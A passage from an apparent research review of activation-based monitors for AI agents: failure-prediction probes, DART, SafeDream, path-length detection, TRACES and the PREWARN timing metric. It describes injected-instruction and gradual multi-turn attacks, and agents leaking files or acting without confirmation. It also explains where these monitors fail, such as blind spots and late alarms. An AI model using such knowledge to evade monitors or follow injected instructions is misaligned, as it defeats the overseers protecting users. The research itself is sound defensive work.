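In the team's data, w, the weight of within-task comparisons in the overall AUROC, was at most 0.00068. A predictor that improved from chance to perfect ranking of the runs within every task would therefore raise its overall AUROC by only 0.0003. Scoring each run by its task's past failure rate, without using any data from the run itself, gave an overall AUROC of 0.945.

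A controlled test compares failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for two open models, each with ten attempts at the same 500 programming tasks. They trained linear probes on activations after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. For the first model, they had enough runs to rule out a value above about 0.55. Probes could still read the length of the run so far almost perfectly from the activations, and could identify which software project the task came from. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found much the same for reasoning problems, where predictions of correctness were strong overall but close to chance among attempts at the same problem.

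These results cast doubt on some impressive early predictions. In *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round of TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes. On ALFWorld, the AUROC for the same model was 0.815. No task appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on memorizing tasks. But it could still have learned that long recipes usually end in failure and applied this to new recipes. The same problem could affect the 0.99 on new task types in *Goal-Drift Probes*. Ruan and colleagues ran each TextCraft task eight times, so their recordings could be used to compare runs of the same task.

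The two findings may both be right, because the agents differ in ability. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that monitors based on behavior predicted failures better in weaker agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Qwen2.5-7B is a weak agent by current standards. Probes on its activations may well predict individual failures in advance, but that would be a poor guide to how well probes work on the agents companies now use.

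### Stuck agents and lost runs

Failed ALFWorld runs also look different from successful ones. *ARLArena* (2026) reports that they often consist of prolonged wandering with few attempts to handle objects. Three steps before the end of such a 50-step run, the model's context already contains 47 steps of wandering. A probe could score well by detecting that the agent is stuck, whether or not the agent still has the right goal.

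Experimenters could separate drift from being stuck by comparing each failing run with a successful one that had made equally little progress by the same step. Repeated actions need a different control, since an agent can repeat itself while making progress, for example by opening one cabinet after another. Experimenters could compare runs with equal numbers of recent repetitions, or insert repeated actions into the history of a healthy run. If the inserted actions make the failure score jump, the probe is responding to repetition. *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), a preregistered analysis of 99 coding runs, found a weak sign of wandering in the activations, but it predicted wandering no better than a simple measure of how varied the agent's tool calls were.

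Another problem is that labels taken from the final outcome mark every step of a failed run as failing. *ProAS* (2026) restarted one failed 50-step ALFWorld run from four points, 50 times each, ruling out the action the agent had originally taken at that point. The agent succeeded in 24% of the continuations from step 3, 16% from step 28, 10% from step 40 and none from step 47. Step 3 is therefore labeled a failure even though the agent still had a fair chance of success if it took a different action. By step 47, the run was almost certainly lost, whatever the agent was trying to do.

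If most of the failures in *Goal-Drift Probes* are runs that hit the step limit, a prediction three steps ahead would come shortly before the limit, after the mistakes that caused the failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling a run as failing only from the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct.

Testing a probe three steps before a failure also relies on hindsight, because that point can't be located until the run has failed. The same problem arose with the coding agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a published monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 when each run was 25% complete, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run to read. Much of the difference came from the run's final length, which alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

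In some tasks the outcome may not be settled until late. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked five open models' stated confidence and their uncertainty about each token as they answered difficult questions by searching the web. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, but stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, and confidence in an abandoned line is little help in predicting whether the final answer will be correct. Activations might predict the outcome better than these measures, but they can't encode information the agent hasn't found yet.

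### Labeling each step by its prospects

Kaur and colleagues labeled steps by the agent's prospects at that point rather than by the final outcome. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, then estimated the prospects at each step by letting the agent finish the task several times from there and averaging the results. They labeled a step successful or failing only if its average clearly fit one group and not the other, limiting each kind of labeling error to 10%. For each step and layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish successful steps from failing ones.

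On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time. On ALFWorld, they were right 95% of the time at step 2 but only 60% to 90% from step 4 onward. The team suggests that ScienceWorld gives clearer labels because it awards partial credit. Both sets of figures exclude ambiguous steps, which a live monitor would also have to classify. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 test cases per step, so the differences between steps may be partly noise.

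The probes' high accuracy at step 2 probably reflects how hard the task is rather than drift. The agent has done almost nothing by then, and its chance of success depends mostly on the task. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first step is always the reply "OK," yet the probes were perfectly accurate on familiar tasks at step 2. The team observed that successful and failing runs begin to diverge at step 3.

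Kaur and colleagues also tried a single early intervention, steering the agent slightly at step 3 of ScienceWorld runs along a direction from failing toward successful activations. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, which would be about six of the 525 test tasks and could be chance. In one example, the steered agent measured a temperature in the right order, while the original got stuck in a loop because it mistakenly believed it was already holding the thermometer. Correcting such a belief about the agent's situation needn't involve restoring a lost goal.

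### When repeated runs settle

An agent's early internal state might also show how predictable its later behavior will be. Mehta and Datta (2026) call this representational commitment in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that require looking up facts. For each question, they computed the cosine similarity between the step-4 activations of every pair of runs. They also measured how much the total number of steps varied across the ten runs, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

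Questions with more similar activations at step 4 had less variable runs. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. There was no association at the first two steps. The association also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium, and was much stronger for Llama on a set of yes-or-no questions (−0.83 at step 3).

Much of the association between activations and consistent behavior arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and behave similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted consistency better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the team accounted for that overlap, the activations added no detectable predictive value. The association was also strong on easy questions (−0.57) but near zero on hard ones (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

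Commitment also doesn't indicate that an agent is right. Activations were about as similar for questions that the agent consistently got wrong as for those it usually got right. In a further experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent after step 3 to commit to a strategy. Compared with a neutral message of the same length, this instruction made the activations more similar and cut the variation in run length by 28%, but it didn't improve accuracy. The neutral message also made the activations more similar than they were with no message, but it didn't make the runs more consistent, so similar activations don't always mean that the agent has committed to a strategy.

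This measure compares separate runs and doesn't track changes within a single run. With three partial runs per question, it could distinguish the most consistent fifth of questions from the least consistent fifth with an average AUROC of 0.81. An operator could use it to choose which questions to run again or have a person check, but it wouldn't show which of the three runs was going wrong.

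## Can small internal shifts be added up across turns to give a warning?

Some conversations drift without an attacker, like those in which Lu and colleagues saw the projection onto the Assistant Axis fall, but an attacker can also lead an agent off course. The attacker might split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, or plant instructions in a web page that the agent will read during legitimate work. A monitor that judges each step separately can miss such attacks, so several teams have tried adding up small internal shifts over a whole run. The sums separate attacked runs from harmless ones well if the monitor discounts how activations move during ordinary work. But they give only about one or two turns' notice when an attack builds up slowly, and often almost none when it doesn't.

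### From one shift to a running sum

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor called DART. It divides a run into segments. Each segment is a new piece of context, such as a user message or a tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it. After each segment, DART reads the activation of the last token at one chosen layer. Call this reading h₀ after the system prompt alone, h₁ after the first segment, h₂ after the second, and so on. The shift that comes with segment i is

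δᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁

The team's direction is the difference between the average shift in harmful runs and the average shift in harmless ones, so it contrasts changes in the activations rather than the activations themselves. Projecting a shift onto the direction u gives a score, rᵢ = δᵢ · u, and DART keeps a running sum of the scores:

Aₜ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

DART raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that about 10% of a separate group of harmless runs would exceed it. Before the agent acts again, DART finds the segment with the highest score and adds a reminder to the context that quotes the segment and includes an instruction not to carry it out.

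The sum is simpler than it looks. With three segments, the shifts add up to (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂), and everything cancels except h₃ − h₀. In general,

Aₜ = (hₜ − h₀) · u

so the sum equals the total displacement from the start of the run, measured along u. It keeps no record of the path. If one message moves the activation by 3 and the next moves it back by 3, the sum is the same as if neither had arrived. And if every run starts from the same system prompt, h₀ · u is a constant, so the running sum is just the ordinary projection of the current activation with a constant subtracted. What distinguishes DART from a monitor that tracks a projection is therefore mainly how it builds the direction.

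*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) used the same kind of sum to detect attempts to extract private information from an agent. The paper compared this with a second probe trained directly on total displacement, and the two performed about equally well. The probe trained on shifts raised one false alarm, and the one trained on displacement missed two attacks in an unfamiliar style.

Splitting the displacement into shifts does help find the cause, because each segment has its own score. On a benchmark with planted instructions, the highest-scoring segment contained a planted instruction 78% to 83% of the time for five of DART's six models. A randomly chosen segment would have contained one 22% to 30% of the time.

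### Ordinary work also moves the activations

A direction can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones even if the harmless ones don't score zero. If harmless shifts score slightly above or below zero on average, the sum of the scores moves steadily in any long run, which can hide the effect of one harmful message.

In this invented example, an activation has three numbers. The first rises slowly as the run gets longer. The second rises when a tool result arrives and falls with the next user message. The third rises when the agent reads a harmful instruction. The fitted direction is u = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). The average harmless shift is (0.3, 0, 0), which scores 0.2, and a harmful shift of (0, 0, 6) scores 4. Forty harmless shifts add up to 8, twice the score of the harmful shift. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging a harmless run of forty segments would therefore miss the harmful shift in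 a short run.

DART corrects this by changing the direction. It takes the average harmless shift, scales it to length one to get b, and removes the part of u that lies along b:

u ← u − (u · b)b

In the example, b is (1, 0, 0), so u becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔). Forty harmless shifts now add up to zero on average, while the attack still scores 4. But individual harmless shifts still vary. If a tool result raises the second number by 9, it adds 3 to the sum, nearly as much as the attack, until the next user message reverses it. DART therefore also removes from u the directions along which harmless shifts vary most. Removing (0, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0, ⅔), so the tool result scores 0 and the attack still scores 4. Finally, DART rescales u to length one, which multiplies every score by the same factor.

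In the real data, harmless shifts often lowered the sum. In a diagnostic test on the benchmark with planted instructions, the average harmless shift scored −6 for Qwen3-8B and −28 for Qwen3-32B before the correction. The sum therefore fell throughout each run, and in all 40 attacked runs for each model it was highest at the first segment. In 93% of those runs, the first segment came before any attack. The uncorrected direction distinguished injected segments from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.8, but the highest value of the sum distinguished attacked runs from harmless runs with an AUROC of only 0.41 for one model and 0.48 for the other, slightly worse than guessing.

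Both parts of the correction matter, as these results for Qwen3-8B on the final version of the benchmark show.

| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| Average harmless shift | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
| Average and 1 direction of variation | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| Average and 3 directions | 0.929 | 75% | 10% |
| Average and 7 directions | 0.966 | 65% | 0% |
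| Average and 15 directions | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues also examined what the removed directions encode, and their findings largely matched the invented example. The average harmless shift mostly reflected how far into the run a segment came. The strongest directions of variation separated tool results from user messages, and weaker ones separated one tool from another. Segment length explained little.

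Sixteen directions are a small part of an activation with 4,096 numbers, so the correction can remove most of the ordinary movement and still leave the attack detectable. But it needs harmless runs that resemble the agent's real work. If an operator gives the agent a new tool, the tool's results may shift the activations in ways the correction doesn't cover.

### Scattered attacks and concentrated ones

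Wang and colleagues tested DART on two benchmarks. In ASEval, an otherwise ordinary run contains injected harmful instructions, on average in 1.8 of its 6.7 segments. In MT-AgentRisk, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look permissible, so every turn advances the attack. The benchmark pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools. The test set for each model had 40 attacked and 40 harmless runs per benchmark.

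| Model | ASEval attacks caught, before → after correction | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% → 75% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% → 75% | 15% → 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% → 85% | 35% → 17% |
| Mistral-24B | 40% → 60% | 28% → 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% → 78% | 30% → 17% |

On ASEval, the corrected monitor raised no false alarms for any model, though with only 40 harmless runs per model, the true rate could still be several percent. On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack with or without the correction, and the correction lowered the average false-alarm rate from 20% to 12%.

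The perfect score on MT-AgentRisk is weaker evidence for adding up shifts than it seems. Attacks there last only 3.2 turns on average, and many alarms came when the agent had received just one message. A side experiment with four of the models compared a reminder that quoted the highest-scoring segment with one that quoted the two highest. They quoted the same content in 158 of 160 attacked runs. If the second reminder always quoted two segments when it could, nearly all the alarms must have come on the first message. There were no earlier shifts to add at that point, so these attacks were probably recognizable from the opening request.

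Das and Fioretto also found that attacks could be recognized early. In their main test, an attacker poses as an insurance agent and spends 20 turns trying to get facts about a patient beyond those an insurance agent is entitled to. On 40 held-out conversations, the monitor flagged every attack within the first three turns and flagged very few harmless conversations. With the original threshold, it took up to seven turns to flag live attackers who used unfamiliar styles. The monitor is meant to detect the attacker's intent, so a flag at turn 3 doesn't mean that the language model was about to give in.

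The timing of the alarms is more informative on ASEval, where the attack arrives partway through. After the correction, 84% to 87% of the alarms in attacked runs came at or after the first injected segment. The rest came before the attack and were therefore false alarms. DART checks the activation before the next action, so an alarm at the injected segment can still precede the agent's response to it, but only by the interval between an observation and an action, not by several steps.

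The reminder helped even with so little notice. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. The share of harmless runs that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85% on MT-AgentRisk and stayed at 97% on ASEval. Wang and colleagues counted any attack that didn't end in a refusal as a success. This measure is crude, because an agent can fail to refuse without completing the harmful task. ToolShield, a defense that puts general safety guidelines in the context from the start, lowered attack success on MT-AgentRisk only to 55%.

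Since DART caught every attack on MT-AgentRisk, the remaining 25% comes from agents that ignored the reminder. The reminder can also backfire with small models. On another benchmark, Qwen3-8B carried out 33% of attempts to steal data without the reminder and 87% with it, though the test had only 15 runs. The reminder quotes the malicious instruction, and the model apparently treated the quotation as a new request. Replacing the suspicious content with a note saying that something had been withheld reduced the rate to zero.

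### Noticing an instruction or deciding to follow it

A rising sum could mean that the agent is changing course or that it has read something unusual. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues built a direction from planted instructions and tested it on Qwen3-8B with matched texts. The direction flagged 100% of malicious instructions and none of the long harmless passages, but it also flagged 98% of harmless instructions in the same kind of wrapper. At the threshold they used, it was therefore detecting inserted instructions, whether or not they were harmful.

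The activations did contain some information about harm, since a probe could separate malicious goals from harmless ones with high accuracy when the wrapper was fixed and only the goal varied. But a monitor using a direction like DART's would mostly respond to the wrapper, whether the agent was about to obey the instruction or ignore it.

The signal was much weaker when the agent misbehaved without an injected instruction, for example by sharing a confidential file with an outsider. A direction fitted to such cases gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and one close to chance for the weakest. A more complex classifier did no better. Wang and colleagues suggest that injected text comes from outside and visibly changes the activations, whereas the agent's own bad decision produces activations much like those of an ordinary tool call. If they are right, methods that work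 on attacks may be of little use for studying the drift in the simulated hedge fund, where the agent received no instruction to change its goal.

A steering experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the shift drives the behavior. The team took 37 cases in which Qwen3-14B had carried out an injected instruction and reran the step while lowering the projection. Returning the projection to its average in harmless runs made the agent drop the injected action and continue the user's task at most 16% of the time. A push twice as large at a middle layer worked in 68% of cases. In the late layers, where injected and harmless segments were furthest apart, even the larger push almost never worked. Steering along this direction can therefore change the action, but undoing a shift of natural size at one layer rarely changed it.

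### Sums that keep the history

Because DART's sum depends only on the latest activation, a long harmless stretch can carry it far below where it started, and a later attack then has to make up the lost ground. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, avoid this with a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Their monitor uses activations from Qwen2.5-7B to estimate, at each turn of a conversation, the probability that the model is being led into a harmful reply. It converts the probability to log odds, Λₜ, and updates a total:

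Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here κ is the average log odds in harmless conversations, so an ordinary turn adds roughly zero to the total. The total can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't use a quiet stretch to push it negative and offset later suspicious turns.

Suppose κ is −3 and three consecutive turns each have log odds of −1, or about a 27% probability of being part of an attack. Each turn adds 2 to the total, which reaches 6 after the third turn and sets off an alarm with a threshold of 5. The total therefore accumulates weak evidence, and it would not cancel the way DART's sum does.

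On three sets of attack conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. A reply counted as harmful only if at least two of three automated judges classified it that way. The first harmful reply is a change in the model's own output, unlike the arrival of an injected instruction.

Adding up shifts across turns with CUSUM delayed the monitor's warnings but reduced false alarms. On the largest data set, removing CUSUM lengthened the warning lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. Removing another component, a small network that predicts how the internal state would change over the next three turns, cut the lead from 1.11 to 0.53 turns. When the CUSUM total is high but still below the threshold, this network compares its predictions for messages like those in past attacks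 with its predictions for harmless messages. A large gap between them also triggers the alarm.

The harmless conversations in this test covered the same topics as the attacks, so the monitor couldn't tell them apart by topic. But GPT-4o wrote the harmless ones for the comparison, while the attacks came from existing data sets. Some of the monitor's accuracy could therefore come from differences in writing style.

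Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures another quantity that doesn't cancel, the length of the path that the activation travels:

Cₜ = ‖h₂ − h₁‖ + ‖h₃ − h₂‖ + … + ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

The bars stand for the length of each shift, whatever its direction. If an activation moves 3 units away and then 3 units back, its displacement is 0 but its path length is 6. Kulkarni proposes that an attacker who builds trust, changes the subject and then escalates keeps moving the model's internal state, so the path is longer than in a harmless conversation.

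But path length can only grow, so a long harmless conversation can eventually pass any threshold. Used alone, path length caught 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations. The full monitor therefore uses a classifier made of decision trees to combine path length and four other measures of movement with the activation itself.

With its best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, this monitor caught 89.4% of attacks in a test set of 1,797 conversations from three sources, with a reported false-alarm rate of 2.4%. That rate may be too low, because the rates by source were 2.0% for 200 harmless synthetic conversations and 5.4% for 634 real ones, which would average about 4.6%. On synthetic conversations alone, an earlier version using Gemma 3 27B caught 93.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

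The monitor did much worse on real chats between people and language models, catching only 52% to 58% of the attacks across four models. It did worst on real chats of more than 20 turns, where it caught 31% to 42%. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless chats accumulate so much movement that an attack no longer stands out. Real chats supplied only 166 of the 963 attacks in the mixed test set. Another 200 came from a benchmark that contained no harmless conversations, so the monitor could flag them by recognizing the source. It caught at least 99.5% of those attacks, but none when Kulkarni left that source out of the training data.

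### Longer build-ups give longer leads

A monitor that accumulates evidence needs time to do so. Kulkarni tested this with synthetic attacks in which each turn was labeled harmless, building up to the attack, or openly adversarial. In the original set, the build-up lasted 1.9 turns on average. Kulkarni then generated 329 more conversations with an average build-up of 6.7 turns.

| Model | Short build-up: caught early | Average lead | Long build-up: caught early | Average lead |
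|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 0.18 turns | 66% | 1.25 turns |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 0.31 turns | 77% | 1.50 turns |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 0.22 turns | 80% | 1.64 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.13 turns | 83% | 1.56 turns |

An attack was "caught early" if the alarm came before the first openly adversarial turn. Roughly three quarters of attacks with a short build-up reached that turn without an alarm, but most attacks with a long build-up were caught early.

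The timing of the alarm also depended on the kind of attack. Among the short attacks on Llama, the alarm came an average of 0.7 turns early when the requests escalated gradually, but 0.3 turns late when the attacker tried to misuse the model's tools, which is the case closest to an agent. Kulkarni attributes the late alarms to individual tool requests looking like legitimate ones.

These leads are measured from the onset of the attack, which is the first turn that the generator labeled adversarial, and not from a change in the model's behavior. A model might refuse that request and several after it. Another language model also wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, so the monitored models only read them and produced no behavior that could drift. The labels are somewhat uncertain too. Three other language models relabeled a sample and agreed only moderately well with the original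 labels, and the build-up turns were the hardest to classify. Moving the onset one turn earlier would erase most of the lead, even for the long attacks.

### Reading an observer's internal state

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the monitored model from the agent. It gives the text of an agent's run to a second model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and records the second model's activations at each step. A small network compares these activations with a set of recurring patterns. Another network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, estimates the probability that the run will turn out unsafe.

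TRACES therefore measures the observer's internal state, not the agent's. That state may reflect that the agent's behavior looks suspicious, but it can't reveal anything about the agent that isn't in the transcript. This report classes TRACES as a transcript-only monitor, although it uses the observer's activations to read the transcript. It is practical for agents whose developers don't give access to the agent's activations. However, an early alarm from TRACES is evidence that the transcript contained a clue, not that the agent's internal state changed before its behavior.

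In one example, an agent looked up information about sales leads, stored personal details in a customer database, used access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations, and then created a payment session without asking for confirmation. The risk estimate rose sharply at step 6, before the payment, but someone reading the agent's actions could have noticed the same progression.

Across four benchmarks, TRACES flagged 32% to 62% of unsafe runs before they ended. This is a lenient standard, because the harmful action may come well before the last step, and an auditor can score well by flagging almost everything. Qwen3-4B was just asked to judge the runs on the ATBench benchmark. It flagged 54% of the unsafe ones before they ended, but its overall accuracy was no better than chance.

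Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well each auditor ranked unsafe runs above safe ones while the runs were still in progress, using a score interpreted like an AUROC. TRACES scored up to 0.82 on ATBench, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained TRACES on whole runs labeled safe or unsafe. For unsafe runs, the training also favored higher risk scores for later steps than for earlier ones. A rise in risk scores toward the end of an unsafe run is therefore partly a product of the training and doesn't by itself show that the danger was growing.

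## How is lead time measured, and why can an accurate monitor still warn too late?

Researchers have measured the lead times described so far from different events, including an agent's first edit to a test file, a model's first harmful reply, an attacker's first openly adversarial message and the end of the run. An alarm can be early by one of these measures and late by another. Many monitors are reported with only an AUROC, which ignores when the alarm went off. De Negri and colleagues addressed this with PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation), which scores alarms by their timing, and tested it on repetition loops. Some monitors usually warned of a loop before it began and one never could, even though their AUROCs were almost identical and nearly perfect.

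### Scoring alarms against an onset

PREWARN works for any failure that starts at an identifiable token. It needs a set of replies labeled to show which ones fail and where each failure begins.

The researcher chooses an error budget, such as false alarms on at most 5% of healthy replies, and finds the lowest alarm threshold that stays within it on the validation data. They then run the monitor with that threshold on separate test replies and compare the first alarm in each with the onset. A lower threshold gives a longer lead, so someone who chose the threshold after seeing the test results could report almost any lead. If a missed failure would be worse than a false alarm, as with some harmful content, the budget can limit misses instead.

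Four measures describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of failing replies in which the monitor raises any alarm, early or late.
- The early-warning rate covers only the failing replies with an alarm. It is the share of them in which the first alarm came before the onset.
- The median lead is the middle lead time over the same replies, positive for a warning.
- Warning coverage is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that score above the threshold.

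Judging a monitor requires both its detection rate and its early-warning rate. Suppose ten replies fall into loops, and a monitor raises an alarm in eight of them. If five of its eight alarms come before the onset, its detection rate is 80% and its early-warning rate is 62.5%, so it warns of half the loops before they begin. A monitor that raised only one alarm, before the onset, would have an early-warning rate of 100% but would miss nine loops.

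Warning coverage can also mislead because a monitor that flags every token of a reply covers the whole window. De Negri and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens before the window that the monitor flagged as well. The score seems to rise as the failure approaches only if that share is higher inside the window.

They also compared each monitor with random alarms, which flag each token with the same small probability, set to fit the same budget. A random alarm is equally likely to fall anywhere in a reply, so if every loop began a quarter of the way through, a quarter of the random alarms would come before the loop by chance.

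### Loops in three small models

The team gave 3,630 prompts on math, code, instruction following and medical reasoning to Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. A reply counted as a failure if it got stuck in repetition until it reached that limit. In the main test set, this happened in 3% of Apertus's replies, 8% of Llama's and 9% of Mistral's.

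Claude Sonnet 5 read each reply that had reached the limit, decided whether it was looping, and quoted the place where the loop began. Human reviewers checked every verdict in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops and, among those, accepted the marked starting point in 74% to 92%. Most of the verdicts they overturned involved lists or brute-force searches. For example, a reply that tests N = 41, then N = 42, then N = 43 looks repetitive but is making progress.

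The team trained linear probes on the models' unmodified activations. In the training data, they labeled each loop and the 256 tokens before it as positive so that the probes would learn to fire early. The table gives the early-warning rates, with the probe's median lead in tokens in parentheses. A negative lead means that the median alarm came after the loop began.

| Model | Random alarms, 5% budget | Probe, 1% budget | Probe, 5% budget | Probe, 10% budget |
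|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 25% | 43% (−38) | 66% (172) | 75% (253) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 18% (−250) | 59% (137) | 72% (368) |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 8% (−300) | 26% (−108) | 38% (−57) |

At the 5% budget, the probes detected at least 99% of the loops in every model, while random alarms went off in about a third of them. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all loops that came with a warning. With the probes, this share was 66% for Apertus, 59% for Llama and 26% for Mistral, compared with 6% to 10% for random alarms.

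The Mistral probe detects loops well but gives poor advance warning of them. It flagged 3% of the tokens in the 256-token window leading up to a loop and 5% of the tokens before that window, so its score did not rise as the loop approached. For Apertus and Llama, the share was about three times as high inside the window as before it. The early alarms in Mistral may have come from replies that were prone to looping throughout. Mistral's loops also left less time for a warning. Half of them began within about the first 410 tokens, compared with about 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama.

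With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the typical alarm came after the onset in all three models. An agent's operator may well need a limit that strict, because long runs give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

### A nearly perfect score without a warning

Every loop in this experiment runs to the 4,096-token limit, and very few healthy replies do. De Negri and colleagues therefore included a rule that fires on the last token of any reply that reaches the limit. The rule's AUROC was about 0.999 for all three models, higher than the probe's for Llama and Mistral. But it can never warn in advance, and its median alarm came 2,958 to 3,688 tokens after the loop had started.

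Even random alarms had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. The AUROC here compares replies by their highest token score, and a longer reply has more chances to get a high score. If every token gets a random score, the highest score in a pair of replies is equally likely to fall on any token. For a loop of 4,096 tokens and a healthy reply of 500, the probability that it falls in the loop is 4,096/4,596, or 89%.

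As in the trading example, the timing of the highest score does not affect the AUROC. De Negri and colleagues confirmed this by editing the scores of three Apertus probes. Keeping only the highest score in each reply and setting the rest to the minimum cut the early-warning rate at the 1% budget from 24–43% to at most 2%. Shuffling the scores within each reply raised the rate to at least 95%. Neither edit changed the AUROC. The shuffled version could not run as a live monitor, because it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the reply.

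Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can therefore mean choosing one that warns less. The team compared 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus. The probe with the higher validation AUROC also had the higher warning coverage on the test set in only about two thirds of pairs, where guessing would be right in half. Ranking by warning coverage on the validation set was right in about 97% of pairs. Warning coverage was also seven times as high at the model's best layer as at its worst, although AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer.

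Accuracy is no better a measure. Only about 3% of Apertus's replies loop, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 97% of the time.

### New prompts and long replies

The probes gave early warnings less often on prompts from two sources that the team left out of training, programming contests and medical questions. With the threshold set for a 5% budget on the familiar prompts, the early-warning rate fell to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The median alarm came after onset in all three models. Mistral's rate was below the 20% that random alarms achieved on the same prompts.

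The threshold may explain much of this decline. On the new prompts, the probes raised false alarms in only about 0.3% of healthy replies, far below the 5% budget, so the threshold was stricter than intended. Their early-warning rates were similar to those on familiar prompts at the 1% budget (43%, 18% and 8%). A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost warnings, but an operator who fixes the threshold in advance can't know that the work has changed in this way and would get late alarms.

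Reply length may account for some of the successful warnings. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after most healthy replies have ended. A probe could therefore give early warnings just by scoring text higher as it gets longer. In healthy replies, the probes did flag more tokens the longer the reply ran.

Random alarms are a weak control for this because they are as likely at token 100 as at token 2,000. A stronger control would be an alarm that always fires at the same token, chosen so that only 5% of healthy replies get that far. It would warn of every loop that started later, without using the activations. De Negri and colleagues did not test such a rule, but they compared looping and healthy replies using a second kind of probe, which reads a lightly retrained copy of the model. In Apertus, these probes flagged a larger share of tokens long before a loop than at any of the first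 2,048 positions in healthy replies, which suggests that they detect more than length. In Llama, the share flagged in healthy replies rose to the pre-loop level once the replies were long enough.

The retrained copy also shows why warning coverage needs a comparison. In Apertus, reading the copy at the same layer raised coverage from 19% to 52%, but the early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the loop, in replies that already had an early alarm.

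### Where a failure starts

De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first cycle, before anything has been repeated. Suppose a model writes a 150-token paragraph starting at token 1,000 and then repeats it from token 1,150 until the limit. Under this rule, an alarm at token 1,100 is a detection 100 tokens late. If the onset were the first repeated token, the same alarm would be a warning with a lead time of 50 tokens.

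The stricter rule is better for testing whether internal change comes before the failure. The later one is fairer for comparing a probe with someone reading the text, since the reader has nothing to notice until the paragraph repeats. Mistral's median alarm, 108 tokens after the onset, would still come before a reader could notice the repetition if the repeated passage were longer than 108 tokens.

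Labeling errors can affect the measured lead time as much as the rule does. Across both of Apertus's test sets, Claude placed the onset at least 256 tokens from where the reviewer did in 13 of 139 loops, and in ten of these it was 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. When the onset is labeled too late, an alarm raised after the loop began can be counted as an early warning. On the new prompts, the Apertus probe had an early-warning rate of 58% and a median lead of 68 tokens by Claude's labels. By the reviewers' labels, the rate was 46% and the median alarm came 33 tokens after the onset. These figures come from only about 25 loops, and one reviewer checked each reply, so it isn't known how often two reviewers would agree.

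Researchers also disagree about how to score an alarm that comes before the onset. De Negri and colleagues describe one evaluation of harmful-text monitors that counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. Another credits only alarms inside that sentence. An evaluation of hallucination detectors counts any alarm before the onset as a miss. A monitor that reliably fired 50 tokens early would score very well on the first evaluation and badly on the other two.

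### Counting back from the end of a run

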